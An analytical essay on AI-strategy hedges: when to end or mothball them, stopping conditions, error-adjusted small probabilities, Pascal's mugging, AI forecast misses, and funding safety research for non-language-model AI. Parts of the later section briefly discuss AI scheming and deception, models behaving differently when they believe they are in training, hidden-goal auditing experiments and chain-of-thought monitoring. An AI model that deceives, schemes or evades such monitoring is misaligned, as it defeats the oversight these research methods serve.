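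The case for keeping a hedge team is stronger when only the team's own work can produce the news. In the earlier example of the two-year team, news at the end of the first year will either double the planner's credence of 4% or reduce it to zero. Suppose she could also rebuild a dropped team next year for 0.2. Keeping the team is still worth 0.1 on average. If the news comes from outside, she does better to drop the team now and rebuild it if the news is good, which is worth 0.2. But if the news can come only from the team's work, dropping the team leaves her credence at 4% next year. She would then have no reason to rebuild and the plan would be worth nothing, so she should keep the team.

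She may not need the whole team to learn what she wants to know. If one person could learn the same thing for 0.05 a year, keeping only that person would be worth 0.15, more than keeping everyone. Fisher and Hanemann make a similar point about developing land. If a tiny amount of development reveals everything, there is no need to do more, but if each further step reveals something new, an intermediate amount may be best. They treat the amount needed as an empirical question. They also think learning depends on development less often than it appears to, at least in conservation decisions, because scientists can usually study a forest's plants without clearing any of it.

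Some evidence about an AI hedge will arrive whether or not the planner keeps the hedge. She can read about a change in government policy in the newspapers, for example. But she may not learn whether her preparation would work unless somebody tests it. Such a test provides evidence about A, the loss averted, which matters as much to the break-even credence as the carrying cost does. The people who run the test usually want the hedge to continue, so she should ask for results that an outsider can check. She should also be wary if a team has spent several years giving reasons to wait for its next result and has produced nothing else.

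### Writing the stopping condition in advance

A stopping condition is a commitment to end or shrink a hedge if a specified event has or hasn't happened by a set date. Writing one in advance makes the planner work out whether the evidence could change her mind, and makes it harder for the hedge's supporters to explain that evidence away.

She can sometimes calculate the date. Say her credence is 10%, and she thinks that if the scenario is on its way, there is a 20% chance each year of a clear sign, which would never appear otherwise. Her credence will be 5.4% after three years without a sign and 4.4% after four, so she can plan now to stop after the fourth. If the chance of a sign were only 5% a year, she would have to wait 15 years. Annual reviews would then achieve very little, and she would do better to look for a different sign. (Where restarting is expensive, she should set the date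 by the lower stopping credence instead of 5%, which means waiting longer in both cases.)

A good condition names a quantity, a threshold, the people who measure the quantity and the action that follows. The asteroid groups provide an example, to which SMPAG added a review date. IAWN issues a warning when an object probably wider than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, and issues a new notice if the chance falls below 1%. Three centres calculated the probability for 2024 YR4. After the probability fell below 1%, IAWN kept watching to confirm the drop, and sent its final notice on 24 February.

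Even numerical thresholds can be awkward to apply. SMPAG becomes active for objects wider than 50 metres, but the size estimate for the asteroid 2024 YR4 ran from 40 to 90 metres. The group sensibly met anyway, but it is better to agree beforehand what to do when an estimate spans the threshold. For an AI hedge, a funder might write that unless a named outside group has confirmed a specified technical result by 30 June 2028, the director will cut the team from eight people to two by September. The funder should also name someone other than the head of the team to make the decision if the outside group has closed or can't agree.

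Many conditions for reconsidering a decision fail because they are too vague. If the condition is "We will reconsider when AGI is close," people can disagree indefinitely about whether it has been met. Ord notes that a piece in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the leading AI systems already counted as AGI, while he would set the bar somewhat higher. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see clearly where it begins, but as they climb into it they notice only a slowly thickening haze. The term is therefore much less useful as a trigger than it is for planning from a distance.

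Other conditions are precise but are met too late. McCaslin and colleagues define one warning sign as developers having to disable a power-seeking AI at a cost of more than $5 million. Most people could agree on whether that had happened. But their most informative question is about mass deaths, and a planner who waits for those before rebuilding a hedge has already suffered much of the loss the hedge was meant to prevent. Any sign meant to restart a hedge has to come early enough for her to rebuild it before she needs it.

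A late signal does less harm when it is a signal to stop a hedge than when it is a signal to restart one. If the signal to stop comes a period late, the planner pays for an extra period of a hedge she doesn't need, which costs 1 in the running example, but she loses 20 if the signal to restart comes too late.

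## Can a probability be too low to act on, whatever the stakes?

Suppose a planner reads an argument that puts the probability of her scenario at 0.1%, a fiftieth of the 5% break-even credence in the running example. She finds it so persuasive that further evidence seems unnecessary. A credence of 0.1% would favor dropping the hedge, but it is the right credence only if the argument contains no serious mistake.

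### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for such mistakes. If X is the scenario, then

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound).

Here, P(X | sound) is the probability of the scenario if the argument is sound, and P(X | unsound) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose the planner is 90% sure the argument is sound, and would give the scenario a 10% chance if it were flawed. Her credence should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%. That is about eleven times the argument's figure of 0.1%, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

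The second term, 1% here, sets a floor on her credence. Even if the argument implied that the scenario was impossible, her credence would still be 1%, so lowering the 0.1% to 0.01% would make almost no difference. She can get below the floor only by finding reasons to trust the argument more, or independent reasons to think the scenario unlikely.

The 10% is the hardest number to choose. If an argument against a scenario turns out to be flawed, she should go back to roughly what she would have believed had she never read it, because the flaw is not usually evidence for the scenario.

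Flawed arguments are common even in careful fields. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

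Physicists made a more serious mistake over a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. A safety analysis put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the stars. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion. The original argument was flawed but its conclusion was probably right, which shows that P(X | unsound) can be small.

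*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the Large Hadron Collider. But if the physicist's argument had a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and disaster had a one-in-a-million chance given a flaw, the combined probability would be 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times the original figure. Arguments about AI strategy have no tested physics behind them, so a 10% chance of a serious flaw is a modest allowance.

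### Why the floor does not save every hedge

At 1.1%, the planner's credence is still well below 5%, so she should drop the hedge. To reach 5%, she would have to think either that the argument had about a 50% chance of failing or that the scenario would have about a 50% chance of happening if the argument failed. Anyone who defends a hedge because the argument could be wrong therefore also has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong and how likely the scenario would be if it were.

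A second argument can lower the floor. If it also gives 0.1%, is also 90% likely to be sound, and fails independently of the first, the chance that both fail is only 1%, and the planner's credence drops to 0.2%. Physicists combined arguments in this way for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that any which didn't would keep their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still see. Arguments about AI often share a premise, such as the continuation of a particular trend. If the second argument has a 50% chance of failing when the first one does, her credence drops only to 0.6%.

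Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows of a plausible way this could happen, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel. The floor likewise supports a hedge only if its defenders can describe how the scenario might come about and why the hedge would do more good than harm.

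The argument that the hedge would work could be wrong too. If there is a 10% chance that the hedge would avert nothing, the average loss averted in the running example drops from 20 to 18 and the break-even credence rises to 5.6%. A planner who allows for error only in the arguments against hedges will keep too many hedges.

### How AI forecasts have missed

Past AI forecasts give some idea of how far to trust a confident claim about what AI will or won't do. Forecasters have often expected too little progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored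 33%.

This miss is less dramatic than it looks. The set of problems changes, so later scores could be lower, although the institute will count the result as at least 33%. A reader also pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15. The four previous leaders had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems.

An earlier tournament produced a clearer surprise. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, to AI achieving the gold-medal standard it reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results on four AI tests, including this one. Progress in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The forecasters did not underestimate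 technology across the board, since they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did.

Forecasts of AI's forecasting ability have also been wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had probably matched them on its ForecastBench test by July 2026.

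Other forecasts were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions of 421 people, most of whom had worked on or studied AI, with what happened by the end of 2025.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
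| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The same people overestimated one software test and public concern about technology, and underestimated the cybersecurity test and the companies' revenue. Famous individuals have more often been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, counts four of five settled predictions as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, so this is weak evidence about careful ones.

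Forecasts of when AI will arrive have moved in both directions. Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* covers a less demanding milestone than AGI. In December 2024 the median forecast was December 2026, about two years away. It moved to May 2027 by July 2025 and to June 2028 by June 2026, so after 18 months the milestone was still two years away. By late October 2026 the median was September 2027, more than nine months earlier than in June.

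Part of the move to later dates was justified. In December 2024, forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the milestone would arrive by September 2025. When it didn't, they were right to move the median later. The question is still open, so nobody can yet say which forecast was closest, but the swings show that it would be unwise to end a hedge because one month's median had moved by a year.

This doesn't mean that low probabilities are usually wrong. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that predicted no change did better than individual forecasters, partly because most of the unlikely events on the list didn't happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on a study of about a million settled forecasts, which generally matched how often events occurred but showed a systematic bias on some highly consequential subjects. The planner also can't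 solve the problem by listening only to the people with the best recent record, because in the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

She should widen the AI forecasts rather than move them all earlier or later, because the misses go both ways. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the actual result only 80% of the time, and the misses are evenly split, the chance of a result beyond one end of the range is 10% instead of 5%. In the running example, that increase makes a break-even hedge clearly worth keeping.

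### Pascal's mugging

A stranger stops the planner in the street, claims to have magic powers, and promises to prevent a trillion deaths if she gives him her wallet. She is almost certain that he is lying. But if she gives him a one-in-a-billion chance of telling the truth, handing over the wallet prevents a thousand deaths on average, so anyone who maximises expected value should hand it over. If she lowers her credence to one in a trillion, he can promise to prevent a quadrillion deaths, which keeps the expected value the same.

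This is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described on LessWrong in 2007 (cited in the encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging*). The break-even credence C/A falls towards zero as A grows, so without a limit on A, no credence above zero is too low to act on. The planner can't take the easiest way out, which is to say that her credence is exactly zero, because her reasons for disbelieving the stranger might be flawed.

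Readers of Yudkowsky's post discussed giving a lower probability to outcomes in which very many people are hurt. If the planner's credence falls at least tenfold whenever the stranger adds a zero to the claimed number of victims, the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. This discount is reasonable for a stranger's claim, since lying about a quadrillion deaths is as easy as lying about a trillion, but it is less convincing for a physical danger, whose size doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

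Philosophers call the view that tiny probabilities of great value can outweigh anything certain "fanaticism". *Expected Value Fanaticism* defines it precisely as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite benefit, there is some larger benefit that is better to have with that probability than the smaller one is to have for certain. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* gives the example of a potion that almost certainly kills you, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you and your family a trillion happy years. On average that comes to a thousand years, far more than anyone could expect without the potion, but most people would still refuse to drink it.

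### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

According to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities in 1714, as a solution to his St Petersburg paradox. In one version of the paradox, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of game adds £1 to the average winnings, and there is no limit to the length, so the average is infinite. A player who wanted the highest average would pay everything she owned for one game, although she would have only a 1 in 512 chance of winning £1,024 or more.

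If she ignores every outcome with a probability below one in a thousand, only the first nine count, and the game is worth about £9. With a cut-off of one in a million it is worth £19. Both are close to what a sensible person might pay.

Bradley Monton defends this rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility can end up, with high probability, needlessly poor and close to death. The stranger in the street, for example, could take the planner's wallet every day without ever preventing a death. Nicholas Smith also defends the rule. He argues that a decision is a practical task and, like a measurement, needs only limited precision, so a rational person needn't consider every remote outcome, just as an engineer needn't measure a bridge to the nearest atom.

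The rule can give the wrong answer when a choice has many possible results. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a lottery that picks a whole number at random and pays that many dollars. If the numbers run from −1 to 998, a player loses a dollar at worst and wins $498.50 on average, but each number has a probability of only one in a thousand. A player who ignored probabilities below one in 500 would ignore every possible result, even though the lottery is obviously worth entering. Pruss would keep the rule in an amended form.

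Planners could make the same mistake with AI. A scenario with a 5% chance of starting in the next ten years has about a 0.04% chance of starting in any particular month. A planner who used a 0.1% cut-off and assessed each month separately would ignore the scenario completely. According to a *Summary* of her paper on the far future, Petra Kosonen calls the simplest form of the rule naive discounting and argues that its advice can be unclear. A usable rule has to specify how finely to divide the possibilities before any are discarded.

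Rounding a small probability to zero also distorts other decisions. Barrington (2022) objects in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who excludes a possibility will refuse every bet on it. If she treats one in a million as zero, she won't pay a penny for a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion pounds, although the ticket is worth £1,000 on average.

A cut-off can also make a planner reverse her own decisions. Suppose a disaster requires two independent events, each with a 1% chance, so its probability is one in 10,000. With a cut-off of one in a thousand, she will give up her hedge for almost nothing. If the first event happens, the probability of disaster rises to 1%, and she will pay a large restart cost to get the hedge back. She knew from the start that this might happen and how she would respond, but under the rule she gave that no weight. Philosophers construct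 sequences of trades, called money pumps, to exploit inconsistencies like this.

### The price of every answer

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every answer to this question is hard to accept. Most people would exchange a certain good outcome for a 99% chance of something vastly better. They would then exchange that for a slightly lower chance of something vastly better again. If each exchange cuts the chance by 1% of its current value, about 2,060 exchanges bring it down to one in a billion.

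Someone who accepts every exchange, and thinks that each makes her better off, has given up a guaranteed good for a gamble that will almost certainly leave her with nothing. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless. If she refuses at some point, she passes up an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, which they call timid. A person with a cut-off of 0.1% is timid, because she will refuse to accept a fall in probability from 0.1001% to 0.0999% however much the prize grows. The remaining option is to say that each exchange is an improvement but the whole series is not, which means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

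People are timid and reckless in ordinary life too. *Summary*, Francis's short account of the paper, describes someone who runs out of toilet paper because walking to the shops carries a small risk of death, and someone who borrows £20,000 from a loan shark for a party to celebrate winning tomorrow's lottery. It is hard to find a general rule that rejects both choices.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, concludes that recklessness is the least bad choice. A *Summary* of his paper explains that his case doesn't assume people should maximise expected value. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to accept even stranger results. Like the person with the cut-off, she will refuse some very attractive trades. She must also either rank two pairs of gambles differently even though they have the same structure, or let absurdly small differences in probability decide her choice.

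In his oddest example, she avoids fanaticism by putting a ceiling on value, so that each extra benefit counts for less as the world's total gets closer to the ceiling. The importance of a benefit today then depends on how much good the world has already contained, including how happy the ancient Egyptians were, so she might have to consult an Egyptologist before choosing between two charities. She could even know that she would prefer the first charity whatever the Egyptologist told her, and yet have to choose the second if she didn't ask. These two objections work only if she judges outcomes by the total value in the world, which many people don't.

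Wilkinson has shown that rejecting fanaticism has consequences that are hard to accept. He concludes that some prize would be large enough to justify a one-in-a-billion gamble, but leaves open whether any actual project offers one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory, so a planner would be unwise to base a budget on either side of the dispute.

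### Which AI hedges depend on this dispute?

Most AI hedges don't depend on the answer to this question. A 5% chance is 50 million times as large as the one-in-a-billion chance in the potion example. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* discusses a research project with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of success. Pruss takes it as obvious that any sensible cut-off is below 1%. Scenarios with credences of 1% to 10% are therefore outside the disputed range, and the ordinary comparison of pA with C applies to them. Huw Price makes this point about AI disasters in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), saying that the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, which is lower than many experts' estimates but still millions of times the probabilities that philosophers argue about.

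Extremely low credences are also hard to defend for any AI scenario with a plausible mechanism, because the argument against the scenario could be wrong. If the planner would give a scenario a 10% chance without that argument, she has to be more than 99.9% sure of the argument to get below one in 10,000, and few arguments about AI deserve that much trust.

Some hedges do fall in the range because they need several unlikely things to happen together. For example, an inspection scheme might be useful only if governments agree on a pause, a particular pair of countries leads it, data centres still use a certain chip, and no existing agency can do the work. If each condition has a 5% chance given the others, the scheme has one chance in 160,000 of mattering, so it would have to avert a loss 160,000 times its cost. A more general scheme that depends on only one or two of the conditions would almost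 certainly be a better use of the money.

Even in a scenario likely enough to plan for, a small team may have only a tiny chance of making the difference. Suppose a scenario has a 5% probability, and the team's work would cut the chance of human extinction in that scenario by one in a million. The team then has one chance in 20 million of preventing extinction, which is worth 400 lives on average in a world of eight billion people. Under a rule that ignores chances below one in a million, the team should stop. But if 10,000 such teams had separate effects of the same size, they would together cut the chance of extinction in the scenario by about one percentage point, and under the same rule they should all stop. It makes more sense to apply any cut-off to the whole field's combined effect.

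Like the hedge, one more grant for the main plan, research on language models, has only a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe. A funder therefore can't reject the hedge because its probability falls below a cut-off and then give the money to the main plan. She has to compare the two chances, however small they are.

For the few hedges that rest on a minute probability of a vast loss, the planner should first ask whether the work could make the loss more likely. A team studying an obscure route to catastrophe might prevent it, but might also help cause it by drawing attention to it. If she thinks the chance of preventing it is two in a billion and the chance of helping cause it is one in a billion, the hedge looks valuable when the stakes are large enough. But she can't estimate either number well enough to know which is bigger, and if the chance of helping cause it is bigger, the same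 stakes make the hedge a terrible idea.

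## Should safety research for AI unlike today's language models keep its funding?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks companies have bet hundreds of billions of dollars on the wrong kind of AI. In April 2026 he called the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). If he is right, the most capable AI will arrive only after a paradigm change, in which AI trained or built in a substantially different way replaces today's large language models. Most AI safety researchers study language models, so the work of the few who study other kinds of AI is a hedge against such a change.

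The usual comparison of costs and expected benefits applies here, but it is hard to estimate how much of the benefit would come from this hedge rather than from safety research that would continue anyway.

### Two claims about paradigm change

People often confuse the claim that very capable AI needs a paradigm change with the claim that the first dangerous AI will come from one. Only the second gives a funder a reason to fund safety research for AI unlike today's language models as a hedge.

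Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that LeCun told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, and that he also rejected the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) reports the same view two weeks later. Someone who agrees with LeCun on both points has little reason to fund safety research for AI unlike today's language models. He did warn his audience at Brown that AI agents "might be dangerous" if they act without being able to predict the results, but he was describing a danger from existing systems, since he said almost none of today's agents can make such predictions.

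Gary Marcus, another well-known critic of language models, expects the first AGI to combine ideas from deep learning (neural networks with many layers, which learn from examples) with something else, according to Astral Codex Ten. LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning, though not from language models. Marcus therefore expects a bigger break with present methods than LeCun does, which would probably make the hedge more useful if he is right.

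Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, accepts both claims. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human brain uses a powerful, undiscovered learning algorithm, and that someone will eventually copy or reinvent it. He expects the resulting AI to be far more capable than language models and more prone to scheming and deception. He guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he doubts that language models could wipe out humanity, given their limits, but he allows that they might, and he still encourages people who worry about that risk to work on it.

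Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* suggest a more even split, though the sample is small and old. Of 17 safety experts interviewed in 2023 and early 2024, seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four leaned towards something quite different. One of them, Daniel Filan, pointed out that many people had once expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go, because it was the latest breakthrough. People could be making the same mistake about language models.

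### Can a language model keep learning?

Byrnes bases his doubts about language models on how they learn. During training, a model gets most of its abilities by imitating a vast amount of human writing. This sets its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. After training, it can hold a new idea only in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. People invented science and technology over thousands of years by building new concepts on older ones, with nobody to copy from. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models in a sealed box could do the same.

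A reader of the interview suggests that a million copies of a model could each gather a week's experience, which developers could then use to train the next model. Byrnes replies that the models would also pass on their mistakes and get worse in the long run. Another reader thinks the outcome could be different if the models checked their work against experiments and human reviewers first.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts a simpler solution, in which models get better at keeping and using written notes, which would make a rough form of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) makes a narrower claim than his interview. It argues that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning, but leaves open whether adding a separate training process could.

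Test results from 2026 favour the view that language models will go further. Byrnes's interviewer cited measurements by METR, a research organisation, of how long a task AI systems can handle. The length had reached several hours, perhaps fourteen, although the tests were becoming too easy to give a reliable figure. Byrnes said he would probably not have predicted systems this powerful. The year's progress on ForecastBench and PostTrainBench also favours this view.

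LeCun could accept these results. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as saying that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless" with video or data from industrial sensors. Tests of programming and forecasting don't measure how well models handle such data. Byrnes adds that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specially made training material and have worked especially hard on programming, so progress in programming may not carry over to other skills.

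But an AI system that can do a day's skilled work on a computer could cause serious harm even if it can't understand video or clear a table. The 2026 results therefore make it more likely that language models will become dangerous first, whether or not LeCun is right about their limits.

### How long do approaches to AI last?

The May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten estimates when a successor to the present approach will arrive, using only that approach's age. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue.

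Suppose that an approach has lasted a years, and that today is equally likely to fall at any point in its life. If r is the fraction of its life that has already passed, its whole life is a/r years. A successor will arrive within t years if a/r is less than a + t, or equivalently if r is greater than a/(a + t). Since r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is

t/(t + a).

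The post dates language models from 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind them. Their age in years, a, is therefore 9, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The post dates modern deep learning from 2010, so a = 16 and the chance of a successor reaches 25% in a little over five years.

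The table applies the formula to five landmarks from the post's history of AI.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Successor within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason step by step (2024) | 2 | 60% | 71% | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% | 56% | 71% |
| Transformers and language models (2017) | 9 | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 24% | 38% |
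| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 5% | 8% | 14% |

The chance of a successor within three years ranges from 5% to 60%, mainly because the rows describe changes of different sizes. Another change as large as the move to step-by-step reasoning may well come soon, but most safety research would probably still be useful after it. The planner should use the row that describes a change just large enough to make much of the existing research useless.

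The starting date is debatable even for a single change. Dating language models from ChatGPT in late 2022 instead of from the transformer would raise the three-year chance from 25% to 43%. The post's choice of landmarks also relies on hindsight, because it lists the steps that led to today's language models. A list written in 2017 might have included AlphaGo.

The weakest assumption is that today is a random point in the life of the approach, because a planner knows more about language models than their age. If they still improve steadily with more computing power, their replacement is probably further off than the formula suggests, and the post expects leading laboratories to avoid risky alternatives while this continues. But the post still expects a successor sooner than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI may speed up the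 search. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, so 25% is only a rough starting point.

A new approach also takes time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. According to the post, most of that time went on scaling up, which companies would not have to repeat. If a successor still needed two years of development, it would have to appear within the next year to matter within three, and the chance of that is 10%. But the successor may already exist, largely unnoticed.

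The formula gives only the chance that someone will invent an equally important approach. The hedge matters only if that approach also produces dangerous AI before language models do. Someone who expects dangerous language models in two years should see just an 18% chance that a successor as important as the transformer even appears by then.

### What would carry over from language models?

Some safety researchers argue that much of their work on language models would carry over to a different kind of AI. Behavioural tests are the clearest case, because they depend only on what a system does. Researchers could use the same tests, and much of the same software, to check whether a new kind of AI has dangerous abilities or behaves better when it believes it is in training.

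Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside an AI system, and some of it would probably carry over to other AI designs. Its methods often break a model's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once, and look at what activates each one. An AI with another design would probably also need only a little of its knowledge for any one task, so the same approach could work.

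Researchers could also reuse their experimental designs. In one design, a team trains a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers try to discover it. They could repeat this with any AI they knew how to train. If they had trustworthy language models, they could also use them to monitor the new systems.

Other work would carry over badly. Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of trouble. An AI that didn't reason in words would have no chain of thought to check. The new systems might also draw different lessons from the same training, so a test that reliably detects flattery in language models might then not work on them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes adds that an AI that never stops learning might fail a test of ability and later work out how to do the task.

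Two of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* would concentrate on language models however likely a paradigm change is, because nobody can study an AI that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes answers that researchers can study the human brain now. According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, he expects brain-like AI to have an explicit reward function, the part of the system that determines what it learns to want. He therefore studies how the brain's reward system makes people care about one another, a subject that research on language models hardly covers.

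Let s be the share of the hedge's benefit that research on language models would provide anyway. The hedge then averts only (1 − s)A, and in the simplest case

p* = C/[(1 − s)A].

In the running example, where C is 1 and A is 20, the break-even credence is 5% if nothing carries over, 10% if half does, and 50% if nine-tenths does. If more than 95% carries over, the hedge isn't worth its cost even when a paradigm change is certain.

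Counting papers can't measure this share, s. Nine out of ten research projects might work when applied to the new AI, but if the tenth was the one that would prevent a catastrophe, s would be close to zero.

The planner also has to match the probability of each change with the share of existing research, s, that would stay usable after it. A modest change is more likely than a radical one, but it would leave more of the research usable. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to a modest change with s at 0.9, and a 4% chance to a radical one with s at 0.2. The hedge then averts an average loss of 0.4 from the modest change and 0.64 from the radical one, for a total of 1.04, barely more than the carrying cost. If she instead combined the 24% chance of any change with the radical change's share of 0.2, she would get 3.84 and wrongly conclude that the hedge is worth far more than it costs.

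Safety research for other kinds of AI can carry over to language models too. In the interview, Byrnes says that language models would become less friendly and more ruthless if they were given open-ended learning. If he is right, work on reward functions would help with future language models even without a paradigm change.

### How much warning would there be, and what does the hedge cost?

Astral Codex Ten predicts little delay if language models stop improving. Leading laboratories would spend a few confused months trying alternatives they already had, and progress would then resume where it had stopped. Safety researchers might therefore have only months between the first public sign of a stall and the arrival of a new approach.

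Byrnes expects the new approach to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most two years, and perhaps in no time at all. He thinks this could take as little as 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* estimates millions for the same progress. He reasons that the new AI would have to reach human understanding without copying people, so most of the difficulty would come before it looked impressive, and going further would then be easy. He also thinks that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train it, so nobody could count on a new data centre as a warning.

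A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replies that developers might combine the new approach with language models, or train it on more human examples than a brain needs. Either could make progress slower and smoother. LeCun's forecast implies even more warning. He told the Brown audience that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI.

Restoring a dropped hedge would also take longer than hiring new researchers. The theorists who left MIRI regrouped after about two years, but developers need a team's results, and a new team has none. Some researchers hope AI will do most safety research by the time the paradigm changes, which could make rebuilding much faster. Byrnes expects language models to remain a helpful tool rather than become independent researchers. Even if he is wrong, people would have to recognise which of the AI's results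 were sound.

No published total for the cost of this hedge seems to exist, but it is probably small. If 1,000 people worked on AI safety, Byrnes's 95% estimate would mean that fewer than 50 of them expected superintelligence to come from something other than language models, and not all of those would study the alternatives. At an assumed $200,000 each, 50 researchers would cost $10 million a year. The work they could do on language models instead matters more than the money, but its value is probably limited because so many people already do it.

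Developers of alternatives have far more money. AMI Labs, which LeCun co-founded to build AI that can predict how the physical world will change, has raised more than $1 billion. In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs, whose models generate and simulate 3D scenes, for about $8.2 billion in shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. These approaches may not lead to AGI, but a promising alternative would probably get funding quickly, which is another reason to expect a short warning.

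### Putting numbers on the hedge

The table shows the formulas' results for three sets of inputs over a five-year period. The inputs are illustrations, not estimates. The costs, loss averted and rebuild times come from the earlier mothballing example. The low and middle cases assume a change as large as the transformer. The high case assumes a change as large as deep learning, which is less likely but would make more of the existing research useless.

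| Illustrative input or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a change this large within five years | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| Chance that it then produces the first dangerous AI within the period | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Credence in the scenario (p) | 4% | 14% | 19% |
| Share that carries over from language models (s) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average warning | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
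| Break-even credence between keeping and ending | 50% | 17% | 7% |
| Expected cost of keeping the hedge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of mothballing it | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Expected cost of ending it | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

The planner should end the hedge in the low case, mothball it in the middle case and keep it in full in the high case.

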